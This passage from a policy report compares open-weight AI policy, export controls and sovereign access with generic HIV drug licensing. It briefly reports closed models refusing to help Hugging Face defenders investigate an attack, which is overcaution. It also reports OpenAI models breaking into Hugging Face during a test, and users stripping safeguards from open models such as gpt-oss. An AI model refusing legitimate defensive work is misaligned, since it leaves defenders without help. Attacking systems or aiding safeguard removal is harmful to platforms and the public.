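G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. They discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the strongest US models, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Macron, the host, planned to push for European access and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The National (2026) reported that European governments expected to stay out of the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for Europe to count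 as a trusted partner. On 17 June, Macron said he expected progress on broadening access within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

Nine days later the Commerce Department's exemption used the same phrase for a different group. Anthropic said those allowed to use Mythos 5 again were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. European users regained access only when the department lifted the whole order, so the G7 idea had not produced any special arrangement for allies by then.

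Canada's demand is less clear. Prime Minister Carney attended the summit, but in the remarks his office published afterwards (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), he discussed energy projects, trade agreements and military equipment, not AI.

Other Europeans wanted to stop depending on permission at all. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call", and some European lawmakers described the US power to shut off access as a "kill switch". Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, expects the cut-off to do lasting damage. After the leaks, foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology, and he thinks distrust has persisted despite the reforms that followed. Before the cut-off, he had also heard complaints that Anthropic had at first limited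 an early review of Mythos to US participants.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held on 17 June, describes most countries as seeking assured access to foreign models while building enough capacity at home to cope if someone cuts off that access. Few believe they can do everything themselves, so the memo suggests that "AI agency", the ability to make choices in the national interest, is a better term than "sovereignty".

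The memo also notes that the cut-off made governments more worried about dependence than about what the models could do. Sovereignty debates in poorer and middle-ranking countries seldom focus on cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI systems that escape control. The participants came from research, industry and civil society, so this is their reading of governments' priorities, not a survey. If it is right, developers who want safety conditions on access will be bargaining with countries that care mostly about avoiding dependence. Health ministers in the HIV disputes could not have treated safety as secondary, since a bad tablet would have harmed their own patients.

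### Five kinds of demand

At the G7, France and the EU asked for **access to a foreign AI service**. The customer gets the strongest models without buying special hardware, but has no protection against another order like the June letter.

Some governments ask for **hosting at home**, often because they worry about data. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's app was unlawfully sending users' data to China, and Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian data. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, points out that American servers expose data too, since a judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced plans for a service for German public bodies that would run OpenAI's models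 in a German cloud built on Microsoft technology. This keeps the data in the country, but the model still belongs to OpenAI. An order worded like the June letter would probably have applied to the service, because the letter also covered transfers within foreign countries.

A country that has **weights to keep and alter** can hold the data and keep the model running. For example, AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, by further training Google's open-weight Gemma and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) describes a chatbot based on SEA-LION that answers learners on a platform run by the ASEAN Foundation in Jakarta. The United States also wants this for itself. Ferrari reports that Palantir and Nvidia offer US agencies a way to run Nvidia's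 open-weight Nemotron models in closed environments and own any resulting weights.

**Training a national model** goes further, because a country then has the method as well as the files. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer, and released it in September 2025 with its training data documented. Alps itself runs on Nvidia chips. Apertus is far weaker than the leading models, but it was meant to be open and multilingual, not to compete with them.

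The last demand is for **chips and power**. Without them, a country's only option among the others is to buy a foreign service. The United Arab Emirates has energy and money, and its company G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American partners. But the site needs Nvidia chips, which the Emirates can import only with US export licences, so even a rich country that owns the building depends on the US government's approval.

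The Stanford memo finds that governments announce far more than they can carry out, since many projects lack money or technical staff. It suggests that each government first decide which uses need the strongest models and which would work with a "good enough" one. A tax office summarising letters can use an older open-weight model for years, but a national cyber-defence agency probably cannot if attackers use newer ones. Ferrari goes further and argues that almost no organisation needs a general-purpose model, because a smaller one fine-tuned on its own data does its actual work better. That may well be true of a logistics company, his example, but it is less obvious for a government facing attackers, because they determine what its model has to do.

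### Where the open weights come from

Most governments that want open weights consider Chinese models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the capable open-weight models. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, it ranked fourth on one widely used index, behind Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

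Western companies release weights too. In July, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI executive, released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights. Ferrari calls it the largest and strongest open-weight model from a Western lab, though weaker than the best Chinese ones.

The Chinese government has made these releases part of its diplomacy. On 17 July, President Xi called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI. Twenty-nine countries had founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization the day before. China also promises training and technical support through partnerships with Southeast Asian, Arab and African organisations. Alibaba, which had kept its largest models closed since late 2025, announced days after the speech that it would release the weights of its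 newest one.

The companies have their own reasons for openness. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes a product director at Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, who said in late 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to the way Huawei sold telecoms networks abroad. In her account, China gives the weights away, sells the products around them, and gains from the dependence that results. If this is right, a country that downloads a free model to avoid relying on one supplier may come to rely on another.

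Advocates of open weights also have interests. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI services that US businesses use through programming interfaces. Its writer works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. The figure is fair evidence that the market is concentrated, though it covers only US businesses.

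Indian generic producers charged for every tablet, whereas Chinese laboratories give their model weights away and earn money elsewhere. Free weights would be easier for many poorer countries to get than any generic drug, but the laboratories will keep releasing them only as long as they find it useful.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, the draft would cover the deployment abroad of AI models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, websites, apps or online software.

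The draft has two categories of export, prohibited and restricted. The prohibited category would cover the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or central government work. Other important large models fall into the restricted category, so companies can export them with permission, according to a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the proposal as aimed at the highest-ranked models, the ones foreign governments would most like to have.

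The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance. The rest is still under discussion. On 22 October an account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both companies' models were already available abroad. The exemption for public technology therefore protects weights that people have already downloaded, but a laboratory that wants to release a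 new model may now have to deal with the government first.

The proposal was still a draft on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Chinese laboratories still led in open weights then, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first in Raschka's comparison.

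In its June letter, the US Commerce Department treated remote use as an export and blocked it for models whose weights never left Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft would control the transfer of the technology as an export and leave remote use alone. A country that depends on American services can lose access at once. Under the Chinese draft, a country would keep its online access and its old weights but might not get new weights. The Chinese rule is gentler in the short run, but it would push users towards services that the Chinese government could restrict later. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

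### US measures against Chinese models

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it considers to support the Chinese military, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls. China responded on 22 June by banning exports of goods with military uses to ten US companies. The Commerce Department, however, postponed adding more than a hundred Chinese firms to its Entity List that month, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre (2026). US companies need a licence to export controlled technology to anyone on that list, and usually don't get one.

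Moonshot's Kimi K3 model raised tensions. In late July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling US models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Uren concluded that the administration had settled its internal argument and would put some Chinese companies on the list.

Not everyone accepted the reasoning. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and might be expected to blame distillation, wrote that it could not explain Kimi K3's performance. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the importance of distillation. If they are right, Moonshot is closer to a rival originator than to a generic producer, and blocking it would protect the incumbents from competition more than from theft.

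Uren also argues against banning foreign open-weight models, because they can help defenders. When OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during a test, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards got in the way because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Uren accepts that GLM 5.2's lack of restrictions would also help an attacker, and he expects the Chinese government to become uncomfortable with such releases for this reason.

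An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but it would not remove copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at certain chokepoints.

By early November the US government had still not banned open-weight models, and *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers et al., 2026) was examining what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Companies were divided. Uren cites a source who said that some laboratories or their allies had lobbied for a ban every few months, while the industry letter that Microsoft posted in August defended open weights. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has acted on the July threat against Moonshot.

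### What the APEC ministers agreed

On 23 July, around the time US officials were threatening Moonshot, the United States and China endorsed the same text on open-source AI at a meeting of APEC digital ministers in Chengdu. All 21 member economies of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, backed it, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

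In its statement, APEC (2026) notes "the important role of trusted open-source approaches". It encourages members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment", while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. A separate APEC forum repeated the sentence about models the next day.

The ministers did not define security assurance, say who would judge it, or say whether "open-source" covers models that come without their training data. They only encouraged members to act and acknowledged that members have different approaches, so the United States could sanction Moonshot and China could restrict its exports without contradicting the text.

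In the Chengdu statement, ministers also encourage "voluntary sharing" of AI knowledge and technologies "on mutually acceptable terms", which sounds much like a voluntary licence. Unlike the Doha declaration, the statement does not confirm that governments may do anything without the owner's consent, and no participant seems to have asked for that.

### Matching the demands to the drug routes

The table pairs each demand with its nearest equivalent in the history of medicines. The matches are inferences from the two records, and none of the governments or writers in this section proposes them.

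| Demand in AI | Nearest drug route | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a foreign service | Buying the originator's brand, perhaps at a discount | Patients keep the tablets they have bought, but a service stops at once |
| Trusted-partner access | A voluntary licence limited to chosen countries | The supplier's government picks the countries |
| Hosting a closed model at home | Storing imported medicines in the country | The supplier can still withdraw the model |
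| Published weights | A voluntary licence | Usually open to every country, without know-how or quality checks |
| Distillation | Reverse-engineering a medicine | The copy is only approximate |
| Training a national model | Developing new medicines | The result can be much weaker and still be useful |
| Chips and power | Factories and raw materials | Very few companies can supply the most advanced chips |
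| An order to release weights | A compulsory licence | No known case |

Published weights resemble a voluntary drug licence because the owner decides whether to release them and on what terms. Open-weight licences cover more countries, since a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing normally lets people anywhere download the files. They can also be harder to enforce, because a developer cannot easily find everyone who has a copy, whereas a drug company that cancels a licence can take the factory to court. Some developers may turn to tiered release, giving their strongest models only to users who accept conditions, which would be more like the drug licences that excluded Colombia.

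Moonshot released Kimi K3 without any threat of a compulsory licence, and a country that wants its successor cannot use such a threat to get it. The Stanford memo lists other kinds of leverage, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable local data, but warns that a country may be able to use them only once before suppliers go elsewhere. Brazil, by contrast, could threaten a compulsory licence over one HIV drug after another. Countries with no minerals, market or data to offer have very little to bargain with, although they could pool their buying, as international programmes did to get low prices for HIV drugs. The memo also discusses a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware that would suit middle-ranking powers if they agreed on common standards.

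Distillation plays the role in AI that reverse engineering played for Indian chemists after 1970. The barrier is mostly contractual, since US laboratories' terms of service forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train rivals. Ferrari argues that the result is perverse, because Chinese laboratories distil American models and face little enforcement, while Western open-weight developers obey the terms and learn from Chinese models instead. Thinking Machines has disclosed that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for part of Inkling's training.

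Ferrari supports a proposal from Microsoft's chief executive and the analyst Ben Thompson for a law that would stop companies from forbidding distillation. Such a law would do for AI roughly what India's Patents Act did for medicines, by letting others make a similar product by their own method. One important difference is that Ferrari wants the law at least for US companies so that American developers can compete with Chinese ones, not to help poorer countries. Another is that an AI laboratory can block a suspicious customer or limit what its service reveals, which the maker of a tablet sold in pharmacies cannot do.

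No government is known to have forced a developer to release the weights of a leading model. In AI policy, "compulsory licence" refers instead to the use of copyrighted works for training. In December 2025 an Indian government department published a working paper that proposed such a licence for AI developers. Authors could not opt out, and developers would pay a fixed share of their AI revenue to collecting societies. A study for the European Parliament recommended a compulsory scheme at almost the same time, as Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* reports. Neither document is binding, and the payments would probably not amount to much for any one author, according to Plagiarism Today.

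These proposals reverse the positions in the drug disputes. AI companies would receive the licence, and writers, artists and publishers would lose the right to refuse. India has proposed letting companies build models from copyrighted work without the owners' consent, but it has not proposed letting others copy those models without the companies' consent.

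## The case for open weights and the case against, argued from medicines

The current dispute over open weights is about developers who publish them by choice. Some people want governments to leave those developers alone and help other countries use their models. Others think that some models are too dangerous to publish. Both sides can draw on the history of generic medicines.

Most people who argue for or against open weights don't mention medicines. The technology companies that signed an industry letter in July 2026 compared open weights to open-source software. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban on Chinese models to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The European think tank Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that one serious incident could turn the public against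 open models, as accidents turned it against nuclear power. In both arguments below, the claims about AI therefore come from the people named, but the medical premises and the step from medicines to AI are inferences from the drug record. Abungu and colleagues do connect the two fields, but they don't fall clearly on either side, because they use the HIV campaign to ask how poorer countries might affect the risk of an AI catastrophe.

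### The access reading

In the pro-access reading of this history, most of the people who warned that copied medicines would be unsafe profited from having no competitors. Their warnings could still be true, but the profit motive is a good reason to ask for evidence.

The AI dispute has a close parallel. On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two rivals were both warning Washington policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed developers stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration, say this could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

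The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. When the US government cut off Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other companies' models had the same capability. By that logic, the order took the capability away only from people who follow rules, which is roughly what supporters of open weights say about a ban on Chinese models. But the article also gives a good reply. Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which is different from publishing a file that anyone can copy and alter for ever.

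The access reading rests mainly on what happened once other companies could make the drugs. The arrangement that emerged, which scholars of global health law call the "AIDS model", combined compulsory and voluntary licensing with generic production in several countries, and international donors paid for much of the treatment. After ten years of this arrangement, originators were still asking $1,033 per patient per year for first-line drugs in poorer countries. The leading treatment now costs less than $45, and about three-quarters of people with HIV receive treatment. At the originators' price, the drugs alone would cost about $30 billion a year, one and a half times what the world spends on AIDS in total.

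The same scholars contrast this with Covid-19, when governments and global health bodies relied mainly on money and donations and let originators decide whom to supply. A year after the first vaccines were registered, people had received about nine billion doses, only 1% of them in low-income countries. COVAX, the international scheme for buying vaccines, delivered less than half of its initial goal of two billion doses. For AI, this suggests that money gives a country little protection if the owner, or the owner's government, can refuse to supply it. Anthropic's foreign customers were paying for Fable 5 when they lost access to it.

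Supporters of open weights make similar claims about cost and control. The signatories of the July letter argue that an organisation can run a small specialised model for everyday tasks, pay for the strongest models only when it needs them, keep its data to itself and avoid being locked into one supplier. Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, calls openness "a path to long-term independence" and connects it to people's power over the AI they use.

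*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, by Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation in the Journal of Democracy, extends the argument to people threatened by their own governments. Gladstein describes a dissident planning a protest at night. If she uses a closed service, the company can read her questions, and her government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Paying for the service usually requires a card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. If she downloads a model instead, she doesn't need the company's permission or have to trust it with her questions. Gladstein's foundation has trained dozens of activists to use AI, and some have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists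 need. For now, many activists would have to find a powerful computer or trust a hosting company, which can also read their questions.

The last premise concerns testing. Once originators lost control of production, someone else had to vouch for the tablets, and the World Health Organization's prequalification scheme did so for buyers in many countries. On the access reading, this shows that safety never depended on a monopoly, only on a tester whom buyers trusted. The July letter similarly calls on governments to invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation, and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of assuming that closed systems are safer. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a wide community can examine an open one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that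 losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

The best evidence that open models help defenders is still the break-in at Hugging Face, where Claude Opus and Fable were the closed models that refused to help with much of the investigation, according to Brookings. This single case in one field shows that safeguards can get in a defender's way, but not that openness helps defenders more than attackers overall. The comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. Reviewers who find a flaw in public code can fix it for every user who installs the update. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that openness generally makes software safer, but points out that people with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

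Together, these premises support publishing weights, letting countries adapt them, and paying for common testing. The July letter's signatories ask for much less. They address US policymakers, write about American leadership, and ask for restraint in regulation and cheaper computing for American startups and researchers. They don't ask anyone to help poorer countries. A proposal for those countries would also need someone to pay for chips and engineers, as donors paid for drugs in the AIDS model.

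### Who signed the July letter

Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and had 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the French developer Mistral (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, even though both sell mostly closed models (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to a Microsoft count reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft shepherded the letter and reads it as an attempt to head off US limits on open models.

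Many of the signatories would make money if governments took their advice. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for customers. Anyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it, so these companies can earn from open weights no matter who trained them. Nvidia has also acquired Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, according to the Journal of Democracy essay. Mistral and Reflection develop open-weight models, and Andreessen Horowitz, another signatory, invests in AI companies. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Meta keeps its most advanced models closed and publishes others, which undercuts rivals who charge for theirs.

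Signing may not reveal much about a company's lobbying, either. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that OpenAI is said to still be lobbying against open weights after signing.

None of this refutes the letter. Cipla also had a commercial interest when it offered HIV drugs for about a dollar a day, and patients still benefited. But people who discount Anthropic's warnings because of its business should also discount a chip maker's assurance that openness makes AI safer.

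Three possible findings about medicines would weaken the access reading considerably. If quality fell as production spread, its supporters would have to admit that the originators were at least partly right, whatever their motives. If quality held up only where a strong regulator could refuse a product or close a factory, the precedent would support copying under inspection, and a published model need not pass any inspection. And if prices fell mainly because India already had skilled chemists and factories, publishing weights may do little for a country that has neither the engineers nor the computers to use them.

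### The restriction reading

Those who favor restriction argue that drug production spread faster than anyone's ability to inspect it, and that patients died as a result, including children who took contaminated cough syrup. The original drug makers' motives don't affect this argument, because a company can defend its prices and still be right that nobody is checking the new factories.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations see the same gap in AI. Their main complaint is that each developer decides alone whether a model is safe to publish. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. To test it, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba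 released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They may have been right that their models were safe, but outsiders had to take the companies' word for it.

Users have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of various models, and making one takes little money or skill. Özcan and colleagues call each new release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public", a phrase that would also fit a medicine sold without trials.

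Users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose had this effect, and standard tests failed to detect the change. A generic producer can similarly leave an impurity in its tablets by changing a solvent or a temperature, but it has a specification to test each batch against.

The next premise is that drug regulators can act after a mistake and AI regulators mostly can't. An inspector can seize a bad batch and close the factory that made it, but nobody can recall a published file. The Centre for Future Generations quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts, which found no way to roll back every copy of a released model or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. A licence that forbids misuse helps little, because someone who intends harm can ignore it.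 Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, and Chinese researchers reportedly built a military model on it anyway. The Microsoft letter accepts much of this premise, saying that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

Law runs into the same problem, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The European Union's AI Act already applies its full obligations to open models that pose a systemic risk. But after DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, and people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, with little effect on the availability of the files. Unlike a drug factory in India, which has to get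 its tablets through customs and past the importing country's regulator, a developer in Hangzhou can release weights to users abroad without passing any such check.

One developer's caution therefore achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. CEPS gives the example of Anthropic, which released its Mythos model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. That plan works as long as open models stay behind. CEPS cites figures from Stanford's AI Index in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a widely used ranking. It estimates that an open equivalent will appear after about six months, and hopes that defenders could use the time. But the first organisations to get Mythos were companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had to petition for weeks to join them.

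Restriction also appeals to people who worry about harm to those who never used a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the industry letter on 27 July 2026 and disputed its claim that wide access favours defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In his example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to make and distribute even if all went well. This is compatible with Hugging Face's experience, because open models could help defenders against hackers and still help attackers more when the weapon is a virus.

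It follows from these premises that some models should not be published. The people who hold this view want much less than a general ban. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to earn openness by demonstrating safety. Models below agreed risk thresholds would face few restrictions, and more capable models would need stronger evidence. For a model above the thresholds, the centre suggests limiting downloads to vetted researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do, or letting researchers work with the model in a supervised environment without getting the file.

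Drug law does something similar when it lets shops sell aspirin but restricts morphine. Vetted access would give AI a kind of prescriber, which it now lacks. But whoever approved an application to download a model would still not monitor what the applicant did with it afterwards.

The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to keep pursuing open models. It recommends directing public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European open-weight developers where they can do the job. It also suggests controlling the specialised data needed to fine-tune a model for biological weapons, because such data may be harder to obtain than the model. CEPS doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on a file that spreads through mirrors and file-sharing networks, and would put legal duties on the sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

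The weakest step in the case against open weights is the assumption that a rule would prevent dangerous weights from being published. Unless every country with a capable developer adopts the rule, the weights will come from somewhere else. Amodei accepts this and says safety testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China also wants to prevent them.

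### Who gains if models stay closed

Closed developers sell access to their models, and free alternatives put pressure on their prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic, the only leading US laboratory that had not signed the letter, as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public. According to The Next Web, the investor Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's refusal to sign to the threat that open weights pose to its commercial strategy. The Next Web also notes that Anthropic has a particular grievance, because the White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable.

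Amodei addresses part of this charge. He says that banning US businesses from using Chinese open models would "protect US AI companies from competition", and that this has never been his goal. A ban would also do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he does want the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to act against large-scale distillation. He defends these measures as ways to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority, but they would also help Anthropic commercially by slowing the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

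CEPS and the Centre for Future Generations on one side, and the Human Rights Foundation on the other, sell no models, so commercial interest cannot explain their positions. Not everyone who works for a developer takes its public line, either. In late July, more than 1,100 AI employees, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI work, according to Axios.

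The case for restricting open weights is harder to refute from drug history than the case for access, because its supporters can cite either outcome. If copied medicines harmed many patients, they can say that weights will do worse because nobody can recall them. If the copies were mostly safe, they can say that inspectors and recalls kept them safe and that AI has neither. Their conclusion therefore doesn't really depend on the evidence about how safe the copies were.

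The case against open weights would be weaker if generic medicines turned out to be about as safe as the originals even where inspection was weak. That would mean inspection was not what protected patients, and its absence in AI would be less alarming. Supporters of restriction would have to concede that the warnings about generics were mostly a defence of prices, and could argue only from what is special about AI, such as the possibility of attacks on strangers.

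### What each side means by testing

Both sides want models tested, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails. The signatories of the Microsoft letter want governments to fund shared evaluation methods, and they treat the results as information for users and researchers. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker models from startups and universities. Anthropic has also proposed a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority to screen advanced models. Amodei says that tests, not prior assumptions, should settle whether open models carry more risk.

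Current US policy is closer to the letter's approach. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a voluntary evaluation process, under which developers might give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The relevant section says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, according to EconoTimes. The closed developers also disagree among themselves. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions, Axios reported.

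The drug precedent fits neither position exactly. A factory without prequalification could still sell wherever local authorities allowed, but large buyers relied on prequalification. A common test for open models could have a similar effect if ministries refused to use models that failed, even if the testers couldn't stop those models from being published. This would protect the ministries' users but wouldn't restrain attackers, who don't care whether a model has passed.

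### Five questions of fact

The two readings rely on different accounts of what happened to medicines, and evidence could settle some of the differences. They divide on these questions:

1. **Does a copy bring ability?** Some countries won the right to copy a drug, and many can now download a model. It matters whether they could then make the product themselves, and whether they could make the next one without the original developer.

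2. **Did quality fall when production spread?** Deaths from bad medicines do not settle this, because originators have sold faulty products too. A fair answer compares copies with originals, and well-supervised factories with poorly supervised ones.

3. **Who inspected the producers?** A medicine may have been safe because the buying country checked it, because a richer country's regulator did, or because the manufacturer was careful. AI would need a different institution in each case.

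4. **Did anyone find the harm, and could they stop it?** This depends on how long a dangerous medicine stayed on sale after the first injuries, and on how much of it the authorities recovered.

5. **Who was harmed?** A patient usually bears the risk of a bad tablet, and usually hoped to benefit from it. If copied medicines also injured people who never took them, the drug record has more to teach about attacks carried out with AI than it seems to.

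## Licences that carry safety conditions

A third option, between publishing weights freely and holding them back, is to license many producers and attach duties to the licence. The Medicines Patent Pool has worked this way since 2010. A company that wants its licence to copy an HIV drug must accept rules on quality, reporting harm and where it may sell. In AI, some people propose releasing models in tiers, and some developers attach conditions to the weights they publish. Using the Pool's licences as a model for AI is an inference from the drug record. People who want conditions on weights usually take their examples from elsewhere, such as medical databases.

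The Pool licenses each drug to several generic producers, who then compete on price. Originators join voluntarily, though sometimes under the threat of a compulsory licence. Between 2020 and 2025 the Pool obtained licences for 44 products from 22 originators, according to the economists Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026). Its licensees supplied 286 million packs of the most widely used HIV tablet, which combines dolutegravir with two other drugs, to 108 countries, with almost a third of the packs going to South Africa.

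### The dolutegravir licence

ViiV licensed dolutegravir for adults to the Medicines Patent Pool in March 2014. Generic producers get sublicences through the Pool's standard contract, the *Sublicence Agreement Form* (2025).

Each contract names one company. Other companies can get the same licence, but no licensee can transfer it, and licensees can share their rights only with a local distributor that the Pool has approved. A licensee that hires another factory is liable for what that factory does. Licensees must also report any change of ownership, and the Pool can end the licence if ViiV considers the change significant.

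The company may sell in 95 countries. It pays no royalty in 82 of them. In the other 13, which include India, Indonesia and Ukraine, it pays between 5% and 10% of net sales, depending on the country's income. It may sell only to public buyers such as governments, charities and UN agencies in most of those 13.

Before selling in any country, the company normally needs two kinds of approval. One comes from the country's own regulator, unless the country grants an import waiver or accepts the World Health Organization's approval instead. The other comes from the WHO's prequalification programme or from a "stringent" regulator, one of a defined group of established agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Temporary clearance from either can also count. Approval from a lenient local regulator is therefore not enough. If the company sells without the required approvals, the Pool can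 end the licence immediately.

The company must keep a database of reported harm, including problems in pregnancy, misuse and cases where the drug did not work. It must report to regulators as local law requires, and to the Pool and ViiV every six months. If it learns that a regulator is taking action over safety, it must tell the Pool and ViiV within 24 hours. ViiV therefore hears about harm from tablets it did not make. The company must also carry at least $10 million of product liability insurance until ten years after the licence ends.

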